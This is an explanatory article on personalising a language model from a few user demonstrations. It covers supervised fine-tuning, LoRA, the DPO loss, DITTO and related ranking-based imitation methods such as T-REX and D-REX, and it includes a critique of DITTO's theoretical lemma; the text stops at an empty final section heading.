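# Fine-tuning a language model on a few user demonstrations by ranking them above the model's own outputs

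## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the loss that trains on them

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on new data, usually to fit it to a particular task or user. One family of methods takes a handful of examples from one person, ranks each above the model's own outputs for the same prompt, and trains the model on those rankings.

Suppose someone has seven emails in their own voice and wants a model to write the eighth. Any current chat model can write a competent email, but it won't sound like this person. For *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to write sample emails and gave them a GPT-4 draft they could edit or ignore. The participants often changed nearly half of the draft. The paper's main benchmark also uses seven training texts per author.

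A demonstration is a prompt plus a response that the user wrote, edited or approved as the desired behaviour. Here, each of the seven emails is the response in one demonstration, and the request it answers is the prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning on seven emails

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response $y$ of $m$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

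$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Researchers call the model, seen as this probability distribution over responses, a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy picks actions and a reward scores them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation in these terms, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the reward missing. Nobody has a formula for "sounds like me", so that information has to come from data.

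The most direct way to use the seven emails is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. With $N$ demonstrations and model weights $\theta$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that this kind of loss reaches its minimum when the policy matches the distribution that the demonstrations came from. With tens of thousands of demonstrations, this roughly means learning to write like the people who wrote them, but with seven emails, the model has only those emails to match. If their prompts differ, the loss reaches zero exactly when the model reproduces each email word for word with probability one. Memorisation is therefore optimal, and the objective does not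 constrain what the model writes for an eighth prompt. Any useful generalisation happens before training reaches that optimum, which is why Shaikh and colleagues stop SFT early.

How quickly a model memorises its training text depends on the data. In the experiments of *FictionalQA* (2025), Llama and Gemma models trained on batches of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. On the smallest training set, about 66 structured outlines, the training loss fell towards zero while the loss on held-out outlines rose, with almost no period in which both fell. When invented text filled half or all of each batch, the models appeared to go straight to verbatim memorisation. Someone who fine-tunes on seven emails usually mixes in no other text, as in the all-invented batches. The comparison is loose because the outlines were also very uniform in form, and a voice may carry over to new text more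 easily than a made-up fact does.

The problem also persists with more data. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose test accuracy holds steady while their test perplexity climbs, meaning that they give held-out text lower probability. These models also become less robust, less well calibrated and less varied in their outputs. All of these effects appeared at every dataset size in the study.

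Fine-tuning need not change all of a model's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them, the LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the matrix, under 1%. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing, and subtracting $BA$ restores the original model at any time.

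This suits personal models well, since each user needs only a small file. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 take about 354 GB with LoRA and 35 TB without it. Shaikh and colleagues used rank 16 on Mistral 7B. They also tried full fine-tuning for a few authors and saw no significant difference. A model with an adapter can still memorise the demonstrations, because that one matrix has far more trainable numbers than seven emails have tokens.

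### What labelled comparisons cost

The usual alternative to SFT is to train on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. A person can often tell which of two emails is better without being able to write the better one. But each choice conveys at most one bit of information, while a finished email reflects hundreds of small decisions about wording, length and tone.

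Preference training normally needs many pairs. Shaikh and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard pipeline, needs thousands to hundreds of thousands. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested ways of choosing which responses to compare so that fewer labels are needed. Training a reward model (a separate network that scores responses) still took 40,000 samples to match the benchmark scores from the full dataset, although training a language model directly on the pairs took substantially fewer.

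Those figures concern the preferences of a whole population, and one person's taste might be easier to learn. In a small test of this by Shaikh and colleagues, one author wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. Training on pairs sampled from the unadapted model never brought it to the demonstrated behaviour. Even when SFT on the demonstrations first brought the model's samples closer to the target, it needed more than 500 pairs to match the result their own method achieved with the four demonstrations. The number deserves little weight because it comes from one annotator with a stake in the result. The reason behind it is more persuasive: if both emails in a pair are generic, choosing the less generic one conveys very little about how the user writes.

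*P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model, is a partial counterexample. It reached about 73% accuracy on a preference benchmark with three pairs per user, up from about 60% with one, and a fourth pair did not improve accuracy. A few labels are evidently enough for a model to identify a user's taste if it is trained to do so. However, being able to predict which of two emails someone would choose is still far from being able to write the email.

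### The seven emails win

The alternative is to get the comparisons from the user's seven demonstration emails. For each of the seven prompts, the model writes, say, ten emails. Each attempt forms a pair with the user's email for that prompt, with the user's email as the preferred one and the attempt as the negative. This gives seventy preference pairs without anyone having to label them. After some training, the model writes new attempts, which are better than the old ones but still rank below the user's emails, so the supply of pairs has no fixed limit. Attempts from an earlier checkpoint, which is the model as it was earlier in the same training run, can also serve as negatives.

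The idea has two main forms. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), from Shaikh and colleagues, assumes fewer than ten demonstrations. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), from Chen and colleagues, assumes a large set, and its main experiment used 50,000.

The negative in each of these pairs is a sample of what the model currently tends to write, so lowering its probability during training targets the model's stock phrases. SFT also lowers the probability of other text when it raises that of the seven emails, because probabilities sum to one, but nothing in its loss singles out the stock phrases.

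### From comparisons to a reward

Training on pairs requires a link between "this response won" and a number that the model can maximise. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

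Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

Given a reward, the obvious goal would be the policy with the highest average reward. In practice that goes badly, because any reward learned from data is accurate only for responses like those in the data, and a policy free to roam will find odd responses that score well by mistake. It may also collapse onto one high-scoring answer. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

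$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

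### The DPO loss

RLHF normally pursues this objective in two stages: fit a reward model to the pairs, then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Their starting point is a known result, that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

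The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up according to its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute, and for that reason the solution had been of little practical use. But the equation also runs backwards, from the policy to the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

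The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. They enter through each response's log-ratio, which is how far training has raised or lowered its log-probability since the reference copy:

$$\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

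Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. Asking for the policy that makes the observed preferences most likely then gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The preferred response $y_w$ is the user's email in this example, and the dispreferred response $y_l$ is the model's attempt. A response's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is everything inside $\sigma$. The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

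That reference model matters a lot when a person wrote one side of the pair and the model wrote the other. A model usually gives its own samples a much higher probability than someone else's prose. Suppose the user's email starts at a log-probability of −400 and the model's attempt at −150. Both log-ratios still start at zero, because they measure only how far each log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. Without the reference terms, the user's email would start 250 behind, and the loss would push at nearly full strength until training had closed most of that gap.

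Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, print the loss without those terms. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 65 to 325 pairs that ranked Shakespeare's own sonnet endings above the model's, and on a separate classification task. They report that preference training added little to SFT. Because the model is so small and the loss is different, the result is only a reason not to assume that preference training will help.

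The reference model is usually the model after SFT. Where no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by running SFT on the preferred responses. For the email writer, both approaches give the same model, since the preferred responses are the seven emails. With LoRA, keeping a reference takes little extra memory, because it consists of the frozen base model plus a saved copy of the adapter from the SFT stage, while a second copy of the adapter continues training. Switching the adapter off would instead make the original chat model the reference.

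### How hard each pair pulls

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights alters it fastest. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

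Each training step moves against this gradient. The second bracket sets the direction of the step, which raises the probability of the user's email and lowers that of the model's attempt. The first factor, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, sets the strength. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards order the pair wrongly and close to 0 when they order it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

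Shaikh and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the log-probability of the user's email by 20 and lowers that of the model's attempt by 40, the gap between the log-ratios becomes 60. The margin is then $0.05\times 60=3$, and the weight is $\sigma(-3)\approx 0.05$, about a tenth of its initial value.

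| Gap between log-ratios | Margin at β = 0.05 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −3 | 0.95 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A gap of 60 means that the odds between the two emails have shifted by a factor of $e^{60}$, but the change per token is modest. If each email has 200 tokens, the gap corresponds to an average rise of about 10% in the probability of each token of the user's email and an average fall of about 18% for each token of the attempt. Small, consistent shifts in word choice are therefore enough to remove most of a pair's training signal. How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same gap already gives a margin of 6 and a weight of 0.002, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model before its pairs stop having much effect on training.

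## Why a demonstration may be ranked above the model's own output

The user never compared the seven emails with the model's attempts. The label on each pair comes from an assumption about the user, which Shaikh and colleagues state as a definition. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward that this one user would give to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The demonstrations come from an expert policy $\pi_E$, and that policy is the one with the highest expected reward:

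$$\pi_E=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

It follows at once that no policy does better on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(x,y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

"Every policy" includes the model before training and at every checkpoint, so the user's emails rank above samples from all of them.

The assumption that a demonstration is better than the model's own output is more plausible than it first sounds, because the reward reflects one person's preferences. In the user study, one participant received a tidy GPT-4 draft recommending the film *Inception* to a friend and replaced it with a rambling message about *Tenet* that included "lol". The ranking requires only that the rambling message be closer to what this participant wants to send, which is hard to dispute even if many readers would call the draft better written.

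The definition is also stronger than the method needs. Training takes its negatives only from the few checkpoints of one run, so the user's average reward only has to be at least as high as each checkpoint's. This can be true of a user who is far from the best possible writer of their own emails. It can even be true of a user who writes nothing and approves the best of ten model outputs, because the best of ten is usually better than a typical one.

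### Averages and single pairs

The inequality compares average rewards, while the DPO loss compares one demonstration with one sample at a time. Under the strict definition this makes no difference, because a policy that maximises expected reward only produces responses with the highest possible reward for their prompt, so every demonstration at least ties with every sample. Real people don't always write the best possible response, so it is more realistic to claim only that demonstrations are better on average. In that case, some samples can still be better than the demonstrations they are paired with.

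Suppose the user writes careful emails worth 8 three times out of four and rushed emails worth 4 the rest of the time. The model's attempts are worth 6 or 3, equally often. The user then averages 7 and the model 4.5, so the assumption holds comfortably. Pairing emails at random gives four cases:

| User's email | Model's attempt | Share of pairs | User's true lead | Loss under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
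| Careful (8) | Good (6) | 37.5% | 2 | 0.13 |
| Careful (8) | Poor (3) | 37.5% | 5 | 0.01 |
| Rushed (4) | Good (6) | 12.5% | −2 | 2.13 |
| Rushed (4) | Poor (3) | 12.5% | 1 | 0.31 |

One pair in eight has the wrong label. In that pair, training raises the probability of the worse email and lowers that of the better one.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They reply that the step works well in practice, that earlier work in robotics takes it too, and that the pairwise loss is an upper bound on the loss one would really want. The last point uses Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex,

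$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y_E\sim\pi_E,\;y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_E)-r(x,y)\big)\big]$$

The left side (0.08 in the example) is the loss for ranking the two averages, and the right side (0.36) is the average loss over single pairs. The bound implies that any reward function with an average pairwise loss below 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero, must give the user the higher average.

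However, the bound does not guarantee that the fitted reward is correct for individual emails. In the example, the true reward has a loss of 0.36, three quarters of which comes from the wrongly labelled pairs. A false reward that scores all of the user's emails, including the rushed ones, far above every attempt has a loss near zero. Both rewards satisfy the inequality, but training selects the false one because its loss is lower.

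With unlimited data, it is possible to say exactly which reward the pairs favour. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ that both the user and the model sometimes write. The pair with $a$ preferred turns up in proportion to $\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b)$, and the pair with $b$ preferred in proportion to $\pi_E(b)\,\pi(a)$. The Bradley-Terry model matches these proportions for all such pairs at once when

$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

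where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So the Bradley-Terry model can describe these automatic comparisons perfectly well, but the reward it recovers measures how much likelier the user is than the model to write a given response. The user's true reward does not appear in the formula. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, arrive at the same log-ratio by another route, with a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's samples.

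For example, if 60% of the user's emails open with "Quick one" and 3% of the model's do, the opening adds $\log 20\approx 3.0$ to the fitted reward, other things being equal. This is the desired result if the user likes that opening. The ranking works to the extent that the user wants what is distinctive about their writing.

### The same loss, derived from imitation learning

Pairs that rank a demonstration above the model's own output are a convenient source of training data. Shaikh and colleagues also derive them from online imitation learning, in which a learner uses demonstrations and its own new attempts to find both a reward and a policy.

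SFT is the simplest kind of imitation learning, and robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning. Its known weakness is that the learner trains only on situations the demonstrator reached. A model fine-tuned on the user's seven emails has to continue from its own text when it writes, and that text may already be unlike anything in the emails. Online methods let the learner act during training and correct what it does. With a robot, this takes real or simulated movement. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is easier with language models, because the next state is just the text so far plus one token. The model can therefore generate any number of attempts without the user being present.

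The derivation starts from two linked optimisation problems, which the literature describes as a game between two players. The reward player looks for a reward that fits a set of comparisons $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$. The policy player looks for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective of RLHF for this reward, written $\mathcal{J}(\pi,r)$ here. With the policy player's problem nested inside the reward player's, the whole task is

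$$\min_{r}\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{J}(\pi',r)$$

The superscript in $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ indicates that the comparisons include samples from the current policy. One policy's samples rank above another's if the first policy's expected reward is at least as high as the second's. The set therefore contains the comparisons between the user and the current model, and it may also contain any other comparison that agrees with the user's true reward.

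Solving this directly would take a full reinforcement learning run for every small change to the reward. The closed-form solution behind DPO avoids those runs by linking each reward to its best policy. One can then search over policies instead of rewards and compute the reward for which each policy is best, so the constraint holds automatically. Substituting this reward into the reward player's problem gives the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$.

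Ordinary DPO uses preference pairs that exist before training starts, whereas this method creates new pairs from the model's latest outputs during training. Once the model stops writing "I hope this email finds you well", the new pairs mostly reflect the remaining differences between its writing and the user's.

The algorithm takes some gradient steps on each fixed batch of samples before drawing new ones, so it only approximately solves the joint problem. The substitution is also optional, because a few steps of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could update the policy instead, as Shaikh and colleagues note. Either way, the derivation assumes that the comparisons are labeled correctly and doesn't show that they are.

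### Ranked behaviour in robotics and games

Researchers ranked behaviour to learn rewards before they applied the approach to language models. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, traditionally by looking for one under which the demonstrator appears close to optimal. If the demonstrator is clumsy, the learned behaviour is clumsy too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best to train a network with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that it predicts higher total reward for the better ones. It then runs reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards.

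T-REX learned to play eight Atari games, each from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, with the score masked on the screen. The learned policies beat the best demonstration in seven games, sometimes by a lot, as in Breakout, where the policy scored 221 points and the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These results come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate typical performance.

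T-REX also tolerates some wrong labels. In a simulated hopping task, it was fairly robust until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. These results are mildly reassuring about the 12.5% of wrong pairs in the email example. But Brown and colleagues created the errors in the hopping task by swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most of the wrong pairs were probably similar in quality, whereas a user can make larger errors and repeat them.

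T-REX still needs someone to rank the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes that requirement with a method called D-REX. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then makes the clone perform worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more and applies T-REX to these rankings. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again when only the best of three runs is counted.

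Shaikh and colleagues cite D-REX as a precedent for ranking individual pairs based on a difference in average quality. D-REX labels every pair by noise level, although more noise lowers the clone's performance only on average and a particular noisy run may still do well. The ordering is itself an assumption, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. Still, D-REX's labels are much safer than DITTO's, because random button presses almost always make a player worse. A language model's attempt at an email is fluent and may well be good, so DITTO has to rely on the user actually writing a better one.

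The D-REX paper also explains why it helps to rank the options below the best one. Suppose an agent has three options: one good, one poor and one disastrous. A reward of 1 for the good option and 0 for the other two makes the expert's choice optimal, but if the good option disappears, the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the poor option over the disastrous one. Comparisons between the lesser options supply that information. Pairs that only compare the user's demonstrations with the model's outputs have the same gap, because they don't rank the outputs against each other. DITTO's intermodel comparisons are an attempt to fill it.

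*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) puts these methods into one framework. A reward player finds a reward function whose expected values satisfy a set of rankings between behaviours, and a policy player maximises that reward. With the appropriate loss for each case, the framework gives classical inverse reinforcement learning when the only ranking is "expert above learner", and T-REX when the rankings come from a fixed set of demonstrations. DITTO takes its definition of $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ from this framework. Its main changes are the KL penalty and the substitution that removes the need for a separate reward network.

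### Whether the model can surpass the user

T-REX and D-REX aimed to beat their demonstrators and mostly did. Shaikh and colleagues claim that DITTO can do so too, and they support the claim with a lemma adapted from the D-REX paper. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective under the user's true reward, and $\bar r_E$ the average reward of the demonstrations. Lemma 3.1 guarantees that $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]>\bar r_E$ if

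$$\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)-\bar r_E\;>\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This looks like a condition that one could meet in order to earn the conclusion. To see what it amounts to, write the objective value of the trained policy in two ways. The first is the definition, and the second is a result that Shaikh and colleagues prove just before the lemma:

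$$\mathcal{J}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathcal{J}(\hat\pi)=\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Setting the two equal gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]=\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If we move both KL terms in the lemma's condition to the left, the left side becomes this expression minus $\bar r_E$, and the condition simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]>\bar r_E$. The lemma is therefore circular, because its condition and its conclusion are both that the model beats the demonstrations. The proof doesn't depend on how $\hat\pi$ was trained, so the lemma also holds for a policy that has never seen the seven emails.

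The rearranged form helps with intuition. As Shaikh and colleagues note, if $\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)$ is above the demonstrations' average reward, it is enough for the trained policy to be closer to $\pi^*$ than to the reference model. But nobody can check either condition, because $\pi^*$ depends on the user's true reward, which is unknown.

The original theorem in the D-REX paper has more content. It guarantees that the learner surpasses the demonstrator if

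$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal{D})\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward without a KL penalty, $\pi^*$ maximises it, and $J(\mathcal{D})$ is the demonstrations' average. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 contributes 2 to the right side. This condition differs from the conclusion and shows how the learner can surpass the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than the learner loses through its errors.

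That requirement conflicts with the assumption behind the pairs, which is that the user maximises expected reward. If the user does, the shortfall is zero and no policy can do better on the same prompts. The conclusion of Lemma 3.1 is then false for every $\hat\pi$, and so is its condition. The inequality might still hold if new prompts allowed higher rewards than the seven training prompts, but that would hardly count as surpassing the user.

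The weaker assumption, that the user beats the checkpoints in the training run, allows the model to improve beyond the user, but limits how far. Once the model's average performance passes the user's, ranking the user above the model is wrong on average, and further training favours the user's version wherever the two still differ. A theorem by Sikchi and colleagues for their own loss is consistent with this. It bounds the absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's performance, so as the errors shrink, the learner cannot end up far above or below the expert.

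The model could still plausibly do slightly better than the user. The D-REX paper mentions that a cloned policy may slightly outperform its demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly random, presumably because the clone learns the usual choice and not the occasional slip. Likewise, a user who makes a different typo in each email may get a model that makes none. Shaikh and colleagues have no direct evidence either way, because their tests compare methods with one another and never compare DITTO's output with an email that the user wrote for the same task.

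### When the user's version is not better

Sun and van der Schaar say that demonstration data always has higher quality and lower noise, among other advantages. That claim is too strong for a handful of examples by one person. If one of the seven emails is careless and the model writes ten attempts for each prompt, the careless email is the preferred response in ten of the seventy pairs. Generating more attempts per prompt does not reduce that share, because each new attempt for that prompt is also ranked below the careless email.

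Habitual mistakes distort the fitted reward more than occasional ones. Suppose the user misspells "definitely" half the time and the model does so once in 10,000. By the log-ratio formula, the misspelling adds $\log 5000\approx 8.5$ to the fitted reward, nearly three times as much as the user's favourite opening. This can happen even if every pair is labelled correctly, because the user may prefer every one of their emails to every attempt by the model and still not want the misspelling.

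A similar problem arises when the model is already better at part of the task. Suppose the reward is the sum of a score for voice and a score for accuracy. The user's email gets 5 for voice and 2 for accuracy, and the model's attempt gets 1 and 4. Ranking the user's email higher is correct, since its total is 7 and the model's is 5. But the label applies to the whole email, so training raises the probability of the user's inaccuracies along with the user's voice. More pairs of this kind don't help, because the more accurate email is ranked lower in every pair.

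Editing a draft should reduce this problem. If the draft is accurate and the user changes only its wording, the preferred email differs from the model's attempts mainly in voice. Participants in the DITTO user study could edit drafts, although their drafts came from GPT-4 and the negatives came from the much weaker Mistral 7B.

For some tasks, it is a bad assumption that the demonstration is better than the model's output. If a user demonstrates solutions to mathematics problems and gets one wrong, the pairs for that problem teach the model to avoid correct answers. Answers to such problems can be checked independently of the user, which gives more reliable labels. Voice and taste have no outside standard, so the user's preference decides which output is better. Even then, it helps to read a few of the model's attempts next to each demonstration before training, because a demonstration needs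 rewriting if the user prefers one of the attempts.

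## The training loop, step by step

DITTO starts with a short run of SFT on the user's demonstrations. It then alternates between sampling from the model and training on pairs that contain those samples. With the settings that Shaikh and colleagues published for seven demonstrations, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the seven demonstrations with SFT and stop early. Keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model.
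2. For each of the seven prompts, sample ten responses from the current model and store them with the number of the sampling round.
3. Take ten DPO steps, each on a new batch of pairs drawn from the demonstrations and the stored samples.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after 40 DPO steps in total.

The published pseudocode says to continue until convergence, but in practice the step count is fixed.

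Most of this loop runs on standard software. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library includes a DPO trainer that takes a prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred response. DITTO's pairs already have that form, so only the repeated sampling and the rule for filling a batch need custom code.

### What the warm start does

Shaikh and colleagues stop SFT when the training loss on a batch approaches 1.0. If this is the usual average over tokens, the model then gives the user's next token a typical probability of $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. The 200-token email from the earlier example, with a log-probability of −400, starts at a loss of 2.0 and a typical token probability of 0.14. SFT raises its log-probability to about −200. This makes the email about $e^{200}$ times more likely, but the chance that a single sample reproduces it word for word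 is still only about $e^{-200}$.

The warm start brings the model's samples closer to the user's writing. Without it, a chat model writes emails that differ from the user's in nearly every sentence, so the pairs mostly show that the user doesn't write like a chat model. After some SFT, the samples partly match the user's tone and length, and the remaining differences are more specific to this user.

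Stopping SFT early preserves those differences. If SFT ran to its optimum, the model would answer each training prompt with the user's own email, making the preferred and dispreferred responses identical. Their gradients would cancel, and the model would learn nothing from the pair. DITTO samples only on the seven training prompts, so a model that had memorised the emails would have no other prompts on which to make informative mistakes.

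SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations, whereas DPO in practice typically works by lowering the probability of the dispreferred responses, according to Hugging Face. If so, the model learns what the user writes mostly from the SFT warm start, and the DPO stage mostly makes it less likely to produce text the user wouldn't write.

### How long to run SFT before DPO

There is little evidence on how long the warm start should be. Feng and Yang varied its length for GPT-2 on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.46% with DPO alone, 89.77% with DPO after three passes of SFT over the data, and 90.05% with DPO after nine. SFT alone peaked at 89.87%. The longest warm start did best, but the results differ by less than 0.6 points and each setting had a single run. The training set also had 283,011 examples, so nine passes carried far less risk of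 memorisation than they would with seven emails.

Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment is closer to DITTO. GPT-2 received the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the other eleven. Shakespeare's own eleven lines were the preferred response. For each prompt, they sampled ten continuations, discarded those that overlapped too little or too much with the original, and used the worst of the rest as the rejected response. They scored the trained models by chrF, a measure of how many short character sequences a text shares with the original.

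| Pairs for DPO | Number of pairs | chrF after SFT | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 131 sonnets as in SFT | 97 | 41.75 | +0.19 |
| Half the sonnets for SFT, pairs from the other half | 65 | 41.46 | +0.28 |
| Same split, up to five negatives per prompt | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

Neither gain exceeds the standard deviation between random seeds, which was 0.28 for the SFT model at the same sampling temperature. The split in the second row makes the model write negatives for sonnets it has not trained on, which is a sensible precaution. But it leaves SFT with half the data, and DPO only brought the score back to 41.74, the same as SFT alone on all the sonnets. For someone with seven emails, holding out three or four for the DPO stage would probably do even more harm. DITTO uses all seven in both stages and relies on early stopping instead of a split.

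In the third row, more negatives for the same prompts gave no improvement, and the model was best before DPO began. Feng and Yang attribute this to training repeatedly on the same few prompts. DITTO repeats its prompts even more, so it may have the same problem. The evidence for this is weak, because Feng and Yang's loss lacked the reference terms, their model was tiny, and all their negatives came from one fixed model, while DITTO replaces its latest negatives every ten steps.

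### Sampling and ranking

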